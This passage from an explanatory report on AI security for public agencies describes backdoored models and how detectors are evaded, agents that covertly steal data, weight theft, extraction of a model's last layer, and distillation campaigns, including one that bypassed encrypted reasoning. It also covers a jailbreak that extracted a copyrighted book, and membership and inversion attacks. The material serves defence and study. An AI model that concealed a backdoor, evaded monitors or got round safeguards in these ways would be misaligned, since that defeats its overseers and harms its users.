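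Sampling works much better on small data sets. Suppose the office's scoring model learns from 20,000 past claims and a corrupt investigator has mislabelled 50 of them. If a second team reinvestigates 1,000 claims chosen at random, there is about a 92% chance that the sample includes at least one of the 50. The team would have to recheck the facts of each claim, because the claim form may look normal. Records of who labelled each claim would then let the office trace the investigator's other decisions.

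### Scans and tests of the finished model

An agency often receives a finished model without its training data. In 2019, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced a programme called TrojAI for this situation. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) describes how researchers built large sets of clean and backdoored models and challenged outside teams to tell them apart.

The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), identifies two leading methods for detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running it. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computing power but was arguably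 the most successful method in the competitive rounds. Methods that worked on image models often failed on text. Removing a backdoor completely without harming the model remained an unsolved problem, and the report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest language models.

The programme also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that models develop without any attacker. For example, if most training photographs of cows show grass, a model may learn to identify cows by the grass. Somebody who discovers such a shortcut can use it like a planted trigger. Finding a working trigger therefore doesn't prove sabotage.

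A newer scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that feeding a model the special markers that normally frame a conversation can make it repeat fragments of the poisoned data, including the trigger. The scanner then tests short strings from these fragments. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, that result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 20%. The scanner is less reliable when the backdoor produces varied output, such as insecure code.

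Attackers can adapt to scanners too. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger phrase by analysing the weights alone, without running the model. An attacker who knew the method reduced its success to 0 of 16 models without weakening the backdoor. Results on a researcher's own test models may also not carry over to other models. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) tested more than 30,000 models and found that existing detectors that need no clean data failed on most pre-trained models.

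Ordinary behavioural tests reveal little about backdoors because they rarely contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. The agents in *SilentCall* also passed standard benchmarks, and their replies to users did not mention the theft. Checking each action before the agent carried it out worked better. Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor caught every theft and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions, though the test included only one kind of malicious command.

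The benefits office cannot run any of these scans on its agent's closed model, so it has to rely on monitoring and limiting what the agent does.

### Whether government models are a target

Banerjee and Aarne argue that governments are becoming attractive targets. They cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and report that the potential value of Defense Department AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. One compromised model could affect many departments at once. It might degrade their work ("sabotage") or serve the attacker's interests ("subversion"), for instance by writing insecure code whenever it recognises a government project. Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers, since states have the money and skill and have sabotaged industrial systems before.

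There is good evidence that such attacks are feasible and that governments are a valuable target, but much less evidence of actual attacks. The report's example is from 2025, when a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users bypass the model's safeguards. The target was not a government, and the report relies on an account that Pliny co-wrote.

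Banerjee has also argued that victims and attackers both have reasons to keep quiet. That is plausible, but it would be equally true if no attacks had happened. *What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, found that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. This could be the result of a backdoor or an accident of training.

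According to the report, criminals are unlikely to bother with such attacks because theft and ransomware pay better. This is reasonable for the most advanced models, which are expensive to attack, but not for the benefits office, where a fraud ring could profit directly from a corrupt investigator's labels without any technical skill.

### A model that favours its maker

Suppose the office asks its rented language model to compare bids for a new document archive. The model rates its own vendor's product above equally good rivals because its training data contained a lot of the vendor's marketing. Nobody at the vendor intended this. By the usual definitions, this is bias, not poisoning or a backdoor, because there was no adversary and nobody chose a trigger.

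*A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes a case of this general kind, in which the developer xAI acknowledged that a model's behaviour depended on its knowledge of its own origins and said this was unintended.

The office knows what to look for, so it can test for the preference. It could swap the suppliers' names in otherwise identical bids, much as Graf and colleagues did to measure the preferences they had planted. A general search for hidden behaviour would be harder. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that models have countless harmless responses to particular phrases, such as answering in Spanish on request, so a defender has to know what the attacker wants.

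The name-swapping test would not show whether anyone intended the result, since a planted preference and an accidental one can produce the same answers. Evidence of intent would have to come from the vendor's training records and correspondence, which the office may have no right to see. A rival bidder who learned of the preference, even if it was accidental, could exploit it by mentioning that their archive runs on the vendor's cloud service. Whatever the cause, the office should not let the model rank bids in which the model's vendor has a stake.

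## Theft and copying of models

A model's owner is less likely to notice theft than poisoning, because a poisoned model misbehaves while a stolen one works exactly as before. People use "model theft" for three acts: copying a model's weights, working out some of the weights from the model's answers, and training a new model on those answers (distillation). Copying secret weights without permission is theft in the everyday sense. Distillation is a standard technique that developers use on their own models, and people disagree about whether it is wrong to use it on somebody else's.

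### Stealing the weights

A model's weights are stored in ordinary computer files. A thief who copies the files leaves the originals in place, and the developer cannot find the copy, delete it or count how many more the thief has made. The developer also has no way to disable the stolen model, which will still run even after the developer trains a better one.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights would avoid that expense and could run the model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief would also need to know the architecture (how the model's layers fit together), but might infer it from the weights. The provider's filters, usage limits and logs would no longer apply to the stolen copy. By RAND's count, at least one and arguably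 two models that were among the most capable of their time had already leaked irreversibly: a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in early 2024.

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, most of which attackers had already used against other digital systems. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that these fall into nine categories. Some are common attacks on office networks, such as exploiting unpatched software or logging in with a stolen password. Others include breaking into the building, tampering with a supplier's product, and bribing or threatening staff.

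The report also defined five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops professional hackers who attack whatever target looks easy. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 is meant to stop routine operations by the most capable states. Level 5 is meant to stop such a state when the developer has become one of its top-priority targets. SecurityWeek noted RAND's view that existing methods would probably not secure future models that must interact with the internet.

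These levels are based on judgement. The estimates of which attackers could succeed by which routes are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes. A developer that meets level 3 has taken the precautions that specialists thought sufficient in 2024, but the level does not measure how often those precautions fail.

The 2024 report did not cover misuse of the interface that paying customers use, but the biggest copying disputes of 2026 have been about such misuse. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the know-how behind models, with 44 attack routes and five matching security levels. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because an employee can give some of it away in a brief conversation, but RAND thinks that most leading developers may already be taking the measures required at the lower levels.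 Some weights are still on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, though the speaker expected developers to confine them to data centres.

The size of the largest models gives them some protection against theft. Sending a terabyte of weights over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, which gives the owner time to notice. But a benefits office's linear fraud model with 100 features is a list of only about 100 numbers, which a contractor's employee could photograph with a phone.

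### Working out a model from its answers

An attacker may be able to copy the model without help from the contractor's employee. Suppose a branch office clerk can see exact fraud scores. The clerk submits a trial claim, then resubmits it once for each of the model's 100 features, raising only that feature by one unit. If the model is linear, each change in the score equals the weight of the feature that was raised. After 101 claims, the clerk has all 100 weights and can calculate the constant that the model adds to every score.

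Language models have billions of weights and are not linear, so nobody can copy a whole one by solving for its weights from its outputs. But their last layer is linear, and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used that linearity to recover part of several commercial models.

A language model chooses its next word by giving every word in its vocabulary a score. It computes these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. Imagine a model with a width of two, whose internal numbers are *a* and *b*, and with a vocabulary of four words. The last layer gives the words the scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and 2*a* − *b*. The attacker knows none of this and sees only the scores after each prompt:

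| Prompt | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" | "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Row C is exactly three times row A plus twice row B. Every further prompt will also produce a mixture of rows A and B, because the model has only two internal numbers to vary. If the width were three, the third prompt would almost certainly have produced a row that was not a mixture of the first two. The attacker therefore sends prompts until each new row is a mixture of earlier ones, and the number of independent rows is the width.

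Let the matrix W be the last layer, with one row per word and *h* columns, where *h* is the width, and let H hold the internal numbers for each prompt. The scores are Q = WH, and the rank of Q (its number of independent rows or columns) cannot exceed *h*. It equals *h* if the attacker has sent enough varied prompts and no column of W is redundant. Real scores contain rounding errors, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where the independent contributions suddenly became negligible. In a public test model with a width of 2,048, this happened almost exactly at 2,048. For another, with a nominal width of 768, the method gave 757 because the model was effectively using only 757 dimensions.

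From the same scores, the attacker can also recover the last layer, except for an unknown mixing of the internal numbers. In the toy case, the attacker cannot tell whether the model uses *a* and *b* or *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, because either pair would give the same scores with a suitable last layer.

Commercial services showed customers the scores of only the few most likely words, but some let customers add a bonus to the scores of words they chose. An attacker could use the bonus to raise any word into this visible group, compare its score with the others, and subtract the bonus to find its original score relative to theirs.

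Carlini and colleagues recovered the complete last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. Finding the width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo cost under $200, and they estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI approved the extraction in advance and helped confirm the results, and the researchers deleted the data afterward. Both OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive, so these prices no longer apply. The last layer was only a small part of each model. Methods that recover entire networks existed in 2024, but they worked on much smaller and simpler ones.

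### The distillation campaigns

To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, saves the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The new model learns the original's behaviour on the kinds of task in the prompts. It never contains the original's weights and can have a completely different design. The most valuable answers include the reasoning the model writes out before its final answer. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security tasks in which models trained on exact reasoning did better than models trained on summaries of it.

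In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three firms used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the firms went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of other customers. Each account averaged only about 700 exchanges, which an ordinary heavy user could reach. Tens of thousands of near-identical prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts revealed the campaigns.

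The totals are a poor guide to how much each firm gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a tiny addition to the text used to pretrain a language model, but a sizeable set for fine-tuning.

Anthropic says that it identified the firms from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to the new model within 24 hours. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could check it, but the post describes the records without reproducing them. Anthropic also competes with all three firms and used the post to argue for export controls on chips.

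The reported numbers grew quickly. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) covers a later Anthropic report, from September, on five campaigns to distill Claude that involved nearly 200 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed 151 million of those exchanges to Alibaba.

That month the US government made its own accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The advisory states that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these firms' development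 work.

The advisory gives little published evidence for this attribution, and some of its details are puzzling. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. DeepSeek could have used it for later versions, but not in the period given. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download from OpenAI. The agencies may have good intelligence that they cannot release, but readers without access to it have to take the conclusion on trust.

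OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, posted on 30 September 2026, describes a more technical method. OpenAI encrypts its models' reasoning to hide it from customers. The campaign's operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that 4,000 users sent 16,000 such prompts on 24 and 25 July, and that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but was unsure whether all of it was connected. It gave no technical evidence for the link and, when Johnson asked for some, declined for security reasons.

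Moonshot's best-known reply came before either September document. In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who pointed out that Kimi K3 launched only 15 days after Fable 5 went public and joked that training a frontier model so fast deserved a world record. The short gap makes it implausible that Moonshot built the whole model from Fable 5's answers. It is weaker evidence against a late round of fine-tuning, which takes far less time, and it doesn't show whether Moonshot distilled earlier Claude models. The Chinese government also rejected the accusation and said that the country's AI sector had progressed independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot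 AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026).

### Security breach, broken contract or competition

People who call unauthorised distillation a security breach argue first that it violates confidentiality. A provider that sells its model's answers may keep the weights and reasoning secret, and a distiller then gets much of the value of that secret by evading the provider's controls. NIST's taxonomy classifies rebuilding a model from its answers as an attack. Anthropic adds that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those that stop it from helping someone develop a bioweapon. Anthropic gives no measurements to support this, and the same concern applies to any capable model built from scratch without safeguards.

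The provider chose to send nearly every answer that a distiller collects. On the contractual view, a customer who trains a rival model on those answers has broken a promise, and the provider can close the account and sue. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe the distillation campaigns as violations of their terms of service. But a contract binds only those who accepted it. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), some of the labs bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. A lab that only bought transcripts may never have accepted Anthropic's terms.

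In July, several AI experts went further and treated distillation as normal competition. According to Shen, they argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output and that distillation is not intellectual property theft. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* points to the irony of AI companies complaining about data theft when they trained their own models on other people's work. Computer Weekly reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on capabilities that American developers had built. Free-riding may well discourage investment, but that is a question for competition and copyright policy, on which a cybersecurity agency has no special expertise.

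Whether distillation counts as a security breach depends on how the distiller obtained the model's answers. ClawBeat mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys, and using those is a crime whatever the purpose. Moving encrypted reasoning between conversations exploited a bug that OpenAI then fixed, so it meets even the narrow definition of exploiting a vulnerability. A firm that pays under its own name and trains on the answers has broken its contract but has not breached security. Much of the reported traffic is harder to classify, because distillers use false accounts to deceive the provider about who they are but then use the service as designed.

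### Consequences for a public body

Measures against distillation can also affect agencies that aren't distilling models. The US advisory recommends that providers watch for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and that they "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. A benefits office that switched on its agent and fed it a backlog of 50,000 similar documents might look suspicious. The agent would then receive slightly worse answers, and the office would have no way of knowing. An agency could ask for a contract term requiring the provider to suspend suspicious accounts openly instead of degrading their answers.

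Hiding a model's reasoning also has a drawback. According to O'Shei's account of OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, attempts to extract protected reasoning in the company's internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers need the reasoning because it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A clerk would likewise want to see the reasoning to find out why the office's agent changed a bank account number.

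Theft of the office's own fraud model would do more direct harm. A fraud ring with a copy could test millions of claims on its own computer, where the office couldn't see them, then submit only claims with wording that gets past the model. Retraining the model would only partly help, since next year's version would learn from many of the same claims and probably make similar mistakes.

The office can make copying harder by showing branch staff less detail. If it rounded scores to whole numbers, raising a feature with a weight of 0.01 by one unit would usually leave the displayed score unchanged. A clerk could still find claims close to the boundary between two rounded scores and test which changes alter the displayed score, but this takes many more queries, which the office could limit and log. Rounding would also deprive investigators of some detail.

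None of this protects the copies that the contractor holds. The likely thieves are insiders and criminals. RAND designed its security level 3 for these attackers, but the full list of measures is meant for an organization with a leading AI developer's budget. A cheaper start would be a contract that requires the contractor to list every copy, restrict who can open each one and report any loss.

A stolen model can also expose the people whose records trained it. A model with a hundred weights fitted to 20,000 claims reveals little about any one claimant, but a language model fine-tuned on the office's case files might retain whole passages, and a thief could search a copy for them without usage limits or logging. If a claimant later asked the office to erase their data, the office could delete the file and retrain its own model, but it could not change the stolen copy.

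## Personal data leaking from models and the right to privacy

A model can reveal personal data it was trained on even if nobody steals the model. Suppose a benefits office fine-tunes a language model on old case files so that it can draft letters. A clerk who types the opening of a medical letter might get back the rest of it, including a real claimant's diagnosis. An AI agent can also leak personal data if somebody tricks it into sending out a file, but that data comes from the office's storage rather than from the model's weights.

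Memorisation is a model's retention of particular training records in its weights. Extraction is prompting the model to reproduce a memorised record. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record works out whether it was in the training data. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to infer facts about a person, such as an answer on a form the attacker has not seen.

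### Memorised text and extractable text

Researchers had already extracted training text from ChatGPT in 2023 with simple, repetitive prompts, as *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes. The standard test for extraction gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50.

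A model can reproduce a passage from its training data without having memorised it, because a good model can guess predictable text that it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares passages from a model's training data with similar passages written later, using Wikipedia text and OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it matched 7.54% of the training passages, but the same test would flag 1.84% of passages it had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore due to predictability. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and at most 0.04%, so a long match is much better evidence of memorisation than a short one.

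The same comparison shows that a model can memorise much more text than can practically be extracted from it. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later novel by the same author as the baseline. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% could be extracted word for word within 100,000 queries. For one of the books they tested, a passage with the lowest probability that still counted as memorised would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to extract. At a thousand attempts a second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Another book in the training data showed practically no memorisation.

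Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing training text, but these don't always work. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues jailbroke Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got it to output 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word. GPT-4.1 produced 4.0% of the book and stopped after the first chapter. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books in copyright, recovered 10% or less. All the models they tested now have successors.

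Famous books are easy to extract from a model because copies and quotations of them are all over the web, whereas a claimant's medical letter might appear in the training data only once. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of personal data leakage from GPT-J, a 2021 model whose training data included the published emails of the energy company Enron. Given 5,000 prompts of blank email headers, the model produced 374 different real email addresses from its training data. Larger models leaked more, and data repeated in the training set was leaked more.

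### Was this person in the data?

Membership inference relies on models usually making smaller errors on records they were trained on. The simplest attack measures the model's error on a record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the error is below a threshold. A stronger attack trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to earlier research on whether a person's DNA had contributed to published genomic statistics.

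Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to test how well the stronger attack works on language models. They measured success by the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so guessing scores 0.5. Under typical training conditions, the attack never reached 0.7, and it scored 0.553 on the largest model, which had about a billion weights. How easily the attack detected a record's membership did not correlate with how easily the record could be extracted.

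The result is less reassuring for the benefits office, because an organisation with a small set of files may train a model on them several times, while developers often show a language model each pretraining document only once. When Hayes and colleagues halved the data and trained on it twice, the attack's score rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

An attacker can also test whether a document is in a database that a model consults. Makhlouf and colleagues studied an attack that submits part of a document and compares the model's answer with the rest. If the system has retrieved the document, the two tend to be similar. This attack does have an ordinary fix, which is to stop the system from retrieving files the user has no right to see.

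### What a model reveals about a person

Suppose a clerk knows a colleague's exact fraud score, 4.3, and every answer on her claim form except whether she has a psychiatric diagnosis. The clerk submits two trial claims that differ only in that answer. The claim without a diagnosis scores 3.5 and the claim with one scores 4.3, so the colleague must have declared a diagnosis. This attack, called model inversion, works even if her claim was never in the training data.

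Other inversion attacks reconstruct a typical member of a category that the model recognises. Vassilev and colleagues note that the result resembles the training data but is not a training record. The attack still compromises privacy if the category is a single person, as in face recognition, because a typical image of that person shows their face.

Models can also reveal a lot about people through inference. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, found that language models could infer the ethnicity of voters in Florida and North Carolina from their names with up to 84.7% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for a standard statistical method. This is a privacy problem, but it is not a leak of those voters' records, because a model could make the same guess about somebody who appeared nowhere in its training data. Measuring how much a model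 reveals because it was trained on a person's record requires comparing it with a model trained without that record.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns this comparison into a guarantee. Let D be a set of training records, D′ the same set with one person's record removed, and M a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set of possible outputs S,

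P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S],

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. One person's record can therefore change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. A looser version adds a second parameter, δ, for a small probability of accidental leakage. The calculations below take δ as zero.

Suppose an attacker thinks a claimant's record was as likely to be in the data as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. Seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, which gives a maximum certainty of e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The same reasoning works for an attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 99.

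| ε | Largest change in the odds | Maximum certainty, starting from 50% | Maximum certainty, starting from 1% | Average error added to a published count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | about 52% | 1.1% | 10 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% | 1 |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 96.8% | 0.125 |

The last column shows how much accuracy is lost in the simplest case, where the office publishes the number of claims from one area. Adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, with an average size of 1/ε, makes the count differentially private. An average error of 10 hardly matters for a national total of 20,000, but it makes a count of 12 for one village useless.

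Training a model privately also reduces its accuracy. The usual method limits how far any single record can move the weights at each step, then adds noise. The model can still learn patterns shared by thousands of claims, but it tends to lose those that appear in only a few. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a model must memorise some training labels to be nearly as accurate as possible. Most of the lost accuracy is therefore likely to affect people with unusual circumstances, such as the seasonal worker with irregular earnings. Their records are also the ones that a model trained without this protection would be most likely to memorise.

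To avoid this loss, organisations often choose a large ε. The 2020 US census release used 19.61, according to Vassilev and colleagues. If δ were zero, that guarantee would allow an attacker to go from even odds to more than 99.9999% certainty. This is a worst case. The actual leakage may be far smaller but is hard to estimate, and Vassilev and colleagues recommend checking it by experiment. An auditor adds invented records, called canaries, to the training data and measures how strongly they show up in the model's outputs.

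The guarantee also weakens with repeated use. If the office retrains its scoring model every year at an ε of 1, a claim that stays in the data for eight years has a combined ε of 8. Somebody who can compare all eight models could then go from even odds to 99.97% certainty, compared with 73% for a single model. Differential privacy doesn't prevent people from copying the model. It also would not have stopped the clerk from learning about the colleague's diagnosis, because that attack doesn't depend on the colleague's record being in the training data.

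### The argument from the right to privacy

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A public authority may interfere with it only if the law allows this and the interference is necessary in a democratic society for one of a list of aims. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds detailed duties for anyone who handles personal data. Together they support an argument that public bodies must be able to test models for leakage:

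1. A model can contain personal data.
2. A state that trains or uses such a model is responsible for that data.
3. The state must therefore be able to test whether the data leaks.

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, whether models trained on personal data always fall outside this definition. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) concluded that they do not always fall outside it, and that regulators must judge each model separately. As *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* explains, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood is "insignificant" that somebody could extract personal data from it or that its outputs would contain personal data from its training.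 The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

Weights can contain personal data even though no single number in the file stores a claimant's diagnosis. The same is true of a compressed document, which contains personal data because people can recover the text. The objection that weights are not personal data does count against the first premise for some models, such as the office's linear fraud model, which has too few weights to store many personal details. If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it, although "the bar is high" for anonymity, according to an EDPB (2025) presentation.

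Later court proceedings support the premise only indirectly, because they concern copyright. Ahmed and colleagues describe *GEMA v. OpenAI*, in which a German court found that text memorised in a model can itself be an infringing copy. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote. In November 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court considered a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) concludes that training language models on protected works involves reproducing them, but that the questions about training were hypothetical and therefore inadmissible. Such opinions do not bind the court, which may never reach the issue in this case. A copyright ruling also would not settle whether a person is identifiable from a model.

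The second premise is well established for records that the state holds. In *I v. Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues at the public hospital where she worked had read her patient file, but the hospital's logs were too limited to show who had opened it. The European Court of Human Rights found that Finland had violated Article 8 by failing to protect the file, even though she could not prove that anyone had misused it. If the office trains a model on case files and has no way to detect leaks, its claimants are in much the same position as the nurse.

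The premise is weaker when the office rents a closed model. The office is responsible for the files it sends to the provider and for how it uses the answers, but the provider chose the training data and holds the weights. Official guidance is also uneven. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), published for consultation in July, cover collection by private organisations only.

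The GDPR's accountability principle requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, which is the basis for expecting them to test their models. According to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, an organisation that claims its model is anonymous needs evidence that attacks such as model inversion cannot extract personal data. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal to the Council of Europe that is not law, describes a similar approach in which a structured argument backs each claim about an AI system's effect on human rights with evidence.

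Instead of running the tests itself, the office could hire a laboratory or require results from its supplier. But it needs somebody who can tell a good test from a bad one and would notice, for instance, that a supplier counted ten-token matches without a comparison. It also needs somebody who can interpret a clean result. Cooper and colleagues stress that a failure to detect memorisation is not evidence that there is none, because another prompt or method might reveal it. Differential privacy can provide a proof where tests cannot, but the proof is useful only if ε is small.

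### Is extraction too rare to matter?

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies greatly overstated leaks of personal data. The researchers tested models with up to 13 billion weights in 32 languages, giving them the text that came just before an email address or phone number in the training data. The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. In most of these cases, the prompt already contained nearly all of the answer, such as a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. When the researchers counted only prompts with few such clues, the success rate fell almost to zero.

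This seriously challenges studies that count every correct address as a leak. It applies less to the 374 addresses from GPT-J, because blank headers contain no names to work from, though a model that has learned a company's address format could still guess some. Luo and colleagues also did not study fine-tuning or attackers who have a model's weights, so their results are good evidence that strangers' contact details rarely leak from pretraining, but little evidence about a model that an agency has trained repeatedly on its own case files.

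The legal test also applies to each person individually, so a low average risk is not enough. Clyde & Co's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2025) explains that the likelihood of identification must be insignificant for every person whose data went into the model, so one exposed public figure could mean that the whole model is not anonymous. If an attacker could extract the details of 0.1% of the office's 20,000 claimants, 20 people would be exposed.

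An attacker with the model's weights may not need extraction to learn personal data. If the attacker knows that a claimant's file names one of 50 illnesses, they can compute the probability the model assigns to each version of the sentence and pick the one that stands out. This can reveal the illness even if the passage would never appear in a billion ordinary answers.

European data protection law may become more permissive. According to *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy campaign group noyb, EU member states have approved a change to the GDPR that creates "massive loopholes" for AI. But the change would not alter Article 8, which belongs to a separate treaty.

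### A model that reveals only that someone once applied

Suppose the office's model never reproduces a document, but an employer can use it to test whether a job candidate has ever applied for the allowance. Even a yes or no answer is information about an identifiable person, and since the allowance is for people who cannot work, a "yes" suggests that the candidate has been seriously ill. Vassilev and colleagues give the similar example of a medical study in which a patient's presence in the data reveals that they have a rare disease.

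In practice, the employer can learn only a limited amount. Membership inference requires a record to test, and anyone who has the candidate's claim form already knows that the candidate applied. An employer without the form would have to reconstruct it from the candidate's age, address and work history, and would get some of it wrong.

The attack may also be inaccurate. If 100 people in a town of 10,000 have applied, an attack that flags 5% of applicants and 1% of everyone else would flag 5 applicants and 99 people who never applied. More than 95% of its flags would be false. This makes the leak less informative but not necessarily less harmful, because the employer could turn down all 104 people.

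This attack is five times as likely to flag an applicant as anybody else. Training the model with an ε of 1 would have made that impossible, because the ratio could be at most 2.7. With an ε of 8, the guarantee would not rule it out, and the office would need other evidence before calling the model anonymous. Hiding exact scores and limiting queries may be enough for the linear fraud model. The safer choice for the letter-writing model is not to train it on case files, and to let it look up a claimant's file only when the clerk is authorised to read it.

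## Prompt injection and hijacked AI agents

Letting a model look up files on request keeps the files out of its weights but gives an attacker another way to reach them. The attacker writes instructions into a document that the model will read. Prompt injection succeeds when the model follows those instructions against the wishes of its user or the organisation that runs it. If the model is part of an agent, the agent then uses its tools to carry out the instructions.

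### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

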